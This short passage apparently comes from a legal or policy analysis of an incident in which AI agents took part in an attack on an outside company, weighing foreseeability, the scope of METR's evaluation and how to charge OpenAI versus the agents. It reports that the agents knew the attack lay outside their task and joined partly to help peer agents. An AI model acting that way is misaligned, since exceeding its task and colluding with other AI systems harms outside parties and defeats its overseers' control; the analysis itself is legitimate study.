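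That history made more unauthorised communication foreseeable. It doesn't show how likely an attack on an outside company seemed, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of the safeguards. A plan-level charge against OpenAI also wouldn't determine how to charge the agents. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and they joined partly because of a general inclination to help their peers.
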